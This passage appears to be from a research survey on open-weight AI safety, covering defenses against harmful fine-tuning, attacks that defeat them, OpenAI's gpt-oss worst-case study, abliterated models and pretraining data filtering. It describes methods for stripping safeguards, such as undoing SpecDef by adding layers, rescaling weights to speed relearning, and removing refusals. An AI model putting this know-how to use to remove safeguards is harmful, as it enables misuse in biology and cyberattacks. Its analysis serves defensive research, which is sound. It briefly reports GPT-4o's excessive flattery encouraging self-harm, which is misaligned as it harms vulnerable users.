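In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to slow all fine-tuning, whether the data is harmful or harmless. Their method, SpecDef, raises the largest singular value (the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch its input) of some of the model's weight matrices. They prove that doing this in the right layers also raises the largest curvature of the loss, which lowers the highest learning rate an attacker can use.

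SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a large number, α, and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The loss then becomes extremely steep in some directions. If α is high enough, any learning rate low enough to avoid divergence is too low to produce useful changes at the computer's limited precision. The procedure needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

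The researchers applied SpecDef to a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. With α = 10,000, every attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning diverged within about 20 steps. Stopping every run of harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails required an α of one million. Smaller values could speed up an attack because they made the gradients larger without causing divergence. Even with an α of one billion, the model's scores on standard tests changed by only about one percentage point. Three optimizers that adjust to the curvature of the loss also failed against a high enough α.

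SpecDef fails the trainability condition from the 2024 immunization framework because it stops honest users, as well as attackers, from fine-tuning the model. Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows how SpecDef works could undo it.

#### The proved limit

They then prove that the problem isn't specific to SpecDef. Under common assumptions about a network's inputs and components, a developer can raise the curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the model's n layers. An attacker who adds at most (k − 1)n layers can lower that value to

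M^(1/k)

while leaving the model's output unchanged. If M is 10,000, a model with up to four times as many layers brings it down to 10. If the developer squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs up to eight times as many layers. The attacker's cost thus grows in proportion to the size of the enlarged model, but only with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier.

The attack restored the dangerous biology knowledge within a few steps, but only after the researchers had added enough layers. In this test on Llama 3.1 8B, they had only enough computing power to work with one defended layer.

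This limit applies to an informed attacker who can afford to train a larger model. Many people can afford to quadruple the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, but few can afford to do the same with a very large one. The proof also covers only defenses that work by slowing down gradient descent, so Rosati and colleagues conclude that avoiding the limit will require a defense that works differently.

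#### Flat regions

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* builds on the condition-number approach but argues that the earlier theory was incomplete. The usual formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so training may be slow when the condition number κ is high, but it can also be fast.

In the two-weight example, let σ_max = 1,000 and σ_min = 1, so that κ = 1,000. If the attack starts at x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is 500.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.001 takes x to 0 and y to 0.999, which cuts the loss by 99.9%, to about 0.5. If the attack starts at x = 0 and y = 1 instead, removing 99% of the loss at the same learning rate takes about 2,300 steps. κ is the same in both cases, but the gradient is about 1,000 at the first starting point and 1 at the second.

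The paper derives bounds that include the size of the gradients. For very small learning rates, the harmful loss after t steps satisfies

h(θₜ) − h\* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ (h(θ₀) − h\*) − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ ‖∇h(θᵢ)‖²

- h\* is the lowest possible harmful loss, and θᵢ stands for the weights after i steps.
- ‖∇h(θᵢ)‖ is the size of the gradient at that point.
- c is a positive number that depends mainly on the learning rate.

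A high κ makes the first term on the right shrink slowly, and small gradients keep the amount subtracted from that term small. The developer needs both a high κ and small gradients to keep the loss high.

The resulting method, BECON, has two parts. The first creates the plateau. Like Booster, it penalizes how much a single harmful step lowers the loss, with extra weight on the examples whose loss changes most. The second part raises κ. Calculating the curvature of a large model directly would take too much computation, so BECON estimates it from the gradients of small batches of harmful examples, pushing the largest of these gradients up and the smallest down. The paper reports that BECON resisted harmful fine-tuning in both hosted and open-weight settings, while models largely kept their general ability and could still learn harmless tasks.

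Rosati and colleagues had warned that flatness alone is a poor defense, because an attacker can cross a flat region quickly with a higher learning rate. BECON's second part partly addresses this, since high curvature in some directions restricts how high the learning rate can be. But if BECON depends on high curvature, an informed attacker may be able to reduce that curvature. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* treats the proved limit as consistent with its own analysis.

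The new bounds also don't provide a guarantee for real models. They assume that the harmful loss curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of a large neural network. They also depend on the gradients at every step of the attack, but BECON flattens the loss only around the released weights, so a hidden drop further away could defeat it, as it could Booster.

### The value of delay

The developers of these defenses can reasonably object that the tests set too high a standard, since a defense can be useful without being unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues maintain that progress on tamper resistance is "tractable". Qi and colleagues, who are among the critics, allow that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases. They suggest describing a defense the way testing laboratories rate safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with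 a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

By this measure, defenses have so far delayed harmful fine-tuning only briefly. A 2025 review of open-weight safety, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often reported that their defenses resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps in other teams' tests.

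Fine-tuning a small model for a few hundred steps costs very little. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on one such model cost about $200, or two cents a step. When Rosati and colleagues compared older defenses at one learning rate, the undefended Llama 3.1 8B reached 60% on the biosecurity test in about 20 steps, compared with about 30 for RepNoise and 66 for TAR. At two cents a step, TAR's extra 46 steps would cost less than a dollar.

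Besides computing time, an attacker needs to find settings that work. At the lowest learning rate in the same comparison, the TAR model had hardly improved after 510 steps. An unskilled attacker might give up after trying a few settings like this one. A skilled attacker would look for better ones and can then post the modified weights for anyone to download, in which case the defense has delayed only that attacker.

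Delaying an attacker could be more useful on larger models, where each fine-tuning step costs more. The forum post notes that nobody had rigorously studied how the number of steps needed to defeat a safeguard changes with model size. If that number stays at a few hundred, the cost of an attack will rise only as fast as the cost of a step. If it grows with the model, a defense that is nearly useless at 8 billion parameters might deter many attackers at a trillion.

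Slowing down harmful fine-tuning is easiest to justify when no one is trying to defeat the defense. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues recommend it only for accidental misuse, not for deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested conditions close to accidental misuse, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings for these conditions, the StrongREJECT harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against a full-strength attack, models with the tuned defenses still scored at least 0.82. A hosting provider may be able to keep attacks weak enough by limiting customers to a small number of steps and screening out most of the harmful data, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control how others fine-tune it.

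## The return of attention to open-weight models

Independent tests had shown that developers couldn't count on safeguards surviving in a released model. This mattered more by 2025 than it had in 2023, because openly downloadable models had become much more capable. Besides checking whether a model refused harmful requests before release, a few developers began removing its refusals and measuring what it could then do.

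### The gap between open and closed models

The best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. This estimate comes from the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cites slightly older estimates of 6 to 12 months.

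A lag this short limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. It gave a small group of trusted organizations early access so they could prepare their defenses. If the estimate of 3 to 12 months holds for this skill, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between July 2026 and April 2027, and its developer could not choose who used it.

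A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

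### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a study of how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a skilled attacker retrained it. Wallace and colleagues argued that developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts, which describes only the released versions.

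The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. Most attacks used to test defenses instead train a model to imitate example answers.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

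Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below this threshold. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get out of it by jailbreaking. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

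#### Biology

The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did on the biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
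| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Average of four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

On the written test, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability, so a released model's refusal rate can be misleading. The retrained model remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

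Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from using a web browser. Removing refusals is cheap, so an attacker might get much of the benefit for far less than the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed.

#### Cybersecurity

Retraining improved the model much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges from competitions and tested it on a separate set written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

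The gain was small partly because the original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures also had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model managed its time badly or gave up too soon on promising approaches. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

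#### The conclusion and objections to it

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because the researchers did not retrain those models or give them the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the case for release wherever another model matched it anyway. Where gpt-oss scored higher, the study can't show how much of the difference came from the retraining and tools.

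The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than the study's summary suggests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on the SecureBio tests, although the summary states that it underperformed o3. And o3 was no longer the most worrying closed system, since OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology.

The study's "worst case" is also really a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. As better training methods become available, attackers can also apply them to the same weights.

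A more general objection to emphasizing marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available, is that small increases add up. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release looks important, but ten raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers regularly review the cumulative trend and change their threshold for release if necessary.

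The study's conclusion also applies only to one model at one time. OpenAI is retiring o3 on December 11, 2026, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems now outperform PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold. They suggested that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Their examples included TAR and Booster, which did badly in independent tests, and Lisa, which works only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it.

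### Inkling and other later releases

Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, ran a similar but narrower test before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reports that these versions were comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help with these tasks. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

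Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, which corresponds to the first part of OpenAI's study. It doesn't mention then trying to make them as capable as possible in a dangerous subject, and it summarizes the results without giving scores. This makes its conclusion harder to check than OpenAI's. However, the company gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in the same areas.

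The company's reason for the test is that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model, which follows directly from the research on harmful fine-tuning. A developer who accepts this needs to find out before release what the model can do without refusals. Experiments can show this at least partly, whereas nobody has yet shown how to make refusals permanent.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning was still uncommon, and that researchers didn't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call such tests a necessary step before release. They argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and should therefore set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities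 than for a closed model.

Z.AI took a different precaution and released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use its abilities for harm. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then more users gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and may reveal unexpected problems, but it doesn't make the weights harder to retrain once they are public.

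### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

While developers were testing retrained open-weight models, OpenAI was phasing out the hosted fine-tuning service used in many of the early experiments. It began closing the self-serve platform to new training jobs on May 7, 2026, tightened the restrictions on July 2, and will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the model it is based on. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week.

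OpenAI's notice gives the dates of the closure but no reason for it. The timing isn't evidence that harmful fine-tuning was the cause, since a company might close a service for many commercial or technical reasons.

Other companies, including Microsoft and Thinking Machines, still offer hosted fine-tuning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (July 2026) reported that the model, Inkling, could be downloaded from Hugging Face or fine-tuned on Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted service.

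When a model is available both through a provider's fine-tuning service and as open weights, the provider's checks protect its own service but not the public. A customer whose job fails data screening can download the weights and run the same job elsewhere. That takes some effort and computing power, so the checks may still deter casual users or catch accidents.

Most defenses assume a hosted service where the customer supplies the data and the provider controls the algorithm. Tinker's customers can supply their own data, loss function and training loop. A defense like Lisa, which changes the loss during fine-tuning, is difficult to impose on customers who write the loss themselves. The provider can still monitor what they do, test the resulting model and cut off access.

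### Modified models in circulation

Many people are already removing safeguards from open-weight models and sharing the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models ...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 such models in July 2026. The article, which the news site Transformer published that November, covers models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

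Abliteration edits a model's weights directly to remove its ability to refuse requests. In May 2026, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models with safeguards removed in other ways. A defense that only resists fine-tuning would therefore not address the most common way of removing safeguards, at least among models on Hugging Face.

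The two counts use different sets of tags, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth from May to July. Neither is a count of original models, because people can upload several modified versions of the same one. The tags also reflect the uploader's description of a model, not its behavior in a test.

Download figures are even harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That is good evidence of wide distribution, but the figure is for OpenAI's original model, with its refusals intact. The number of users could be higher or lower, since one person or automated system can download a model many times and a single copy can serve thousands of people. The figure also leaves out copies that people pass on elsewhere.

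Even an accurate count of people using uncensored models wouldn't measure harm. Some users want a model for fiction or security research, or are tired of needless refusals. A few people with a capable model and a serious plan could do more damage than all the others combined. According to Casper and colleagues, a major obstacle to weighing the risks of open-weight models against their benefits is the lack of information about how people use them.

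The strongest evidence of harm comes from investigations of particular abuses. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that identified language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. That research shows that such models exist, but not how much crime they have made possible.

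Sharing also means that users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can do this and publish the result for ordinary users to download. But they expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because even running these models takes a lot of computing power.

### The research agendas of 2026

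Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas:

- choosing training data so that models don't learn harmful abilities;
- training methods that make safeguards harder to remove;
- tests of what a model can do after someone has tampered with it;
- staged releases, which let a developer learn from limited access first;
- ways to trace modified models and study how people use them.

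Casper and colleagues set a modest goal for the second area. They believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. This is close to the "weak resistance" that Rosati's group defined in 2024. The list also shows how far the focus had moved from hosted services. Casper and colleagues leave out the monitoring of hosted fine-tuning because it isn't specific to open-weight models.

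The Singapore Consensus calls for much the same research. It describes filtering training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove, and recommends developing better methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. It also recommends testing models against deliberate retraining before they are released.

Bengio and colleagues don't expect these measures to be sufficient. Their 2026 edition adds a separate section on societal resilience, or preparing for misuse that developers fail to prevent. Examples include finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster to defend against cyberattacks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that someone with a harmful model would still have trouble obtaining materials for a biological weapon. Such measures work whether an attacker fine-tuned a model, edited its weights or found the information elsewhere.

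Some funding has followed the renewed attention to open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for projects on open-weight safety. One suggested topic is how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or computing effort. Researchers would need to know this to tell whether a defense delays attackers long enough to be useful. Although Tinker is a hosted service, it is also useful for studying open-weight models because researchers can run many fine-tuning attacks on it without owning the hardware.

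### Continuing work on hosted services

Attention has only partly returned to open-weight models. Entesari and Fazlyab published their fine-tuning-stage defense in September 2026, and Lee's team published its tests of layer freezing in October.

Researchers have also continued to study monitoring. In October 2025, Egler and colleagues introduced an auditing agent. One of those colleagues, John Schulman, was at Thinking Machines, the company that runs Tinker.

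Thinking Machines also proposes hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage in releasing more dangerous models, between letting people use a model over the internet and publishing its weights. The company accepts that fine-tuning access allows worse misuse than ordinary access, but the provider can watch for abuse and withdraw the service. Inkling didn't go through this stage first, since Axios reported its hosted fine-tuning and open weights together. A developer using this stage for a more capable model would need the data screening, audits and training-time defenses that researchers have been building for hosted services since 2024.

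## Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data

Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard that hides knowledge inside a model, so some researchers try to keep the knowledge out. They remove text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data and train a model from scratch on the rest. Experiments in 2026 confirmed that filtering makes a model worse at that subject, but researchers disagree about how hard it is to teach the model the subject afterward.

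### Refusing and not knowing

Fine-tuning affects a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen differently from a model that was never trained on that information, though both are equally unhelpful beforehand. In the 2023 experiments, a few harmful examples were enough to get harmful answers because the models already had the knowledge. The same examples could stop a model without that knowledge from refusing, but its answers would probably be wrong. An attacker who wants correct answers has to supply the missing facts.

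Fine-tuning could still undo attempts to remove dangerous knowledge after pretraining, such as RepNoise and TAR. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which makes the pretraining data a natural place to intervene.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on the remaining data. The models' accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they kept their useful abilities. A larger study published the same month also measured how well the effect persists after fine-tuning.

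### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture richer in scientific papers and instructions. They used unfiltered text for one model and, for the others, the same amount of text without the material on biological risks. The computing contract for all these runs cost $476,000.

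The full filter works in two stages. It first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on risky topics. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then selects which of the rest to remove. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

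The researchers also tested a "strong" filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms. It removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later mixture. The "weak" filter also used the term list alone on the web text but added the classifier for the later mixture, where it removed 5.0%. On a varied set of labeled documents, the term list caught 98% of those on risky topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on such topics.

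#### What the filtered models knew

To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien's team used the biology questions from WMDP, the test that TAR's developers had used. They found that many questions could be answered without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The team removed those 405 questions. It also ran a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

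| Model | Biology risk, options shown | Biology risk, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better than guessing when they could compare the options, possibly because knowing general biology is enough to rule some out. Filtering barely changed their general scores.

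The unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable either. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, scores 64.6% on the version with options shown. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can limit a fairly weak model, but it doesn't show that filtering would do the same for a leading one.

#### Resistance to fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the risky topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training defense that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defenses.

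Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. If the knowledge had only been suppressed in the filtered models, unrelated training should have restored some of it, as it did with RepNoise.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their four attacks on a model took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. The need for data will slow an attacker less if someone else has already collected it.

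#### Information in the prompt

Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two defenses complement each other. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

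This weakness matters more for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the information directly, so the model would add little. That is true of simple facts, but a model might still help a novice understand a difficult paper or combine information from several papers.

The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with incorrect facts, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. Adding them worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

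### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also removes everything else in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show much dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They aimed to reduce the models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology.

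A classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. Pretraining then minimizes

−Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

where xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<t₎ is the text before it, and mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model therefore never practices predicting a medical token, but it can still read one while predicting the next word. A stricter version also replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either.

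In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. This advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with the stricter version of token filtering was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

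Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining by pushing a model's activations towards a random direction. At the largest size, models trained with the stricter filter needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as models treated with RMU, while models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

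One worry about filtering is that a model may need to recognize a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with the stricter token filter refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Recognizing unfamiliar material seems to be enough for a blanket refusal but not for finer distinctions, since the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

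### Protein models

Developers also filter the data for models that work with biological sequences. Wei, Siegel and Henderson give the example of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Scale AI, a partner in their study, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found any safeguards on only 1.4% of biological AI models that aren't language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

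In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a more controlled test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins, so they could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

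Filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. One test measured how well a model ranks mutations by their effects, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement with laboratory results. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the training data excluded viral proteins. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Most of the damage was to one family of viruses, so the average is a poor measure of the effect on other families.

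Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost ability. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took at most 20 hours on one GPU and cost $47 to $79, and restoring smaller models cost less. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not an organized group.

Maiwald and colleagues make a similar estimate for Deep Ignorance. They calculate that a full fine-tuning run cost about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the data. This estimate leaves out the cost of the data, which O'Brien's team expected to be higher than the cost of computing. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so an attacker in this field can avoid that expense.

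The researchers trained each model only once, used a single model design, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. When they removed only some viral families from the data, the 650-million-parameter model mostly got worse at those families, which suggests that it couldn't learn them well from related viruses. Restricting access to new, especially dangerous sequences might therefore keep some abilities out of reach, but it is too late to restrict sequences that are already public.

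### The parameterization objection

Also in October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether filtering was responsible for the resistance that O'Brien's team had measured. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that how fast a model learns depends partly on how its weights represent its behavior, and that this representation is unrelated to the information the model contains.

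#### Same behavior, different weights

Suppose a model's output depends on two weights, a and b, only through their product. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so the two models behave identically. One small step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, changes the product by about

−ηL′(a² + b²)

where L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The sum a² + b² is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. With the same data and learning rate, the second model therefore starts learning about 50 times as fast.

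In a language model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token matters, two sets of weights affect the result only through their product. Multiplying one set by a number and dividing the other by the same number changes how the model responds to fine-tuning without changing any of its answers. This rescaling is quick and requires no training data.

#### Why zero information guarantees nothing

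Rosati and colleagues then consider whether a developer could use the absence of harmful information to guarantee slow fine-tuning. They measure this information as the mutual information between the weights and the harmful data, which is zero when the two are statistically independent, as they are after perfect filtering. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the mutual information, so a guarantee based only on mutual information would have to hold for whichever rescaled version of the model learns fastest.

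They also give an example in which that version learns in one step. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the harmful task be to output X. The model outputs aX, with a = 0 at release, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. Its loss is

½(a − 1)²

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is perfect. It had no information about the answers but already had everything else it needed to learn the task. Similarly, a language model without dangerous biology may know enough ordinary biology to learn the rest quickly.

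#### The test on O'Brien's models

The researchers applied the rescaling to two of the models O'Brien's team had released, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They slowed the unfiltered model and sped up the filtered one, then fine-tuned four versions on questions from the WMDP biology test. Each run had 293 updates, and the table gives results from three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
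|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

As released, the unfiltered model learned faster than the filtered one. When its learning was slowed, the unfiltered model fell behind the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous material. Speeding up the filtered model's learning removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien's team measured was an artifact of how the weights represented the model.

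The test supports the narrower conclusion that slow fine-tuning isn't enough to prove a model lacks knowledge, and that a developer can't promise slow fine-tuning just because the training data was clean. Rosati and colleagues accept part of this distinction in their discussion, writing that their result limits what developers can certify, not whether filtering is useful.

Rescaling also can't explain the filtered models' low scores before fine-tuning, because it doesn't change a model's answers. After fine-tuning, the sped-up filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one on new questions, though this gap is uncertain because there were only 100 questions and results varied between runs. But the researchers didn't test a sped-up unfiltered model, even though their own argument implies that the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each.

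Rosati's team also used a different attack from the one in Deep Ignorance. They trained models briefly on multiple-choice questions, whereas O'Brien's team had trained models on scientific text for thousands of steps. Rosati's team used all 1,273 questions, including 405 that other language models could answer without seeing the question. Some of the apparent relearning may therefore have been practice at spotting the right option. A stronger test would use the original attack, speed up both models, and leave out those 405 questions.

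In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks would probably extract more from their models than the ones they tried. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described filtering as one of the most durable defenses available.

### DETER

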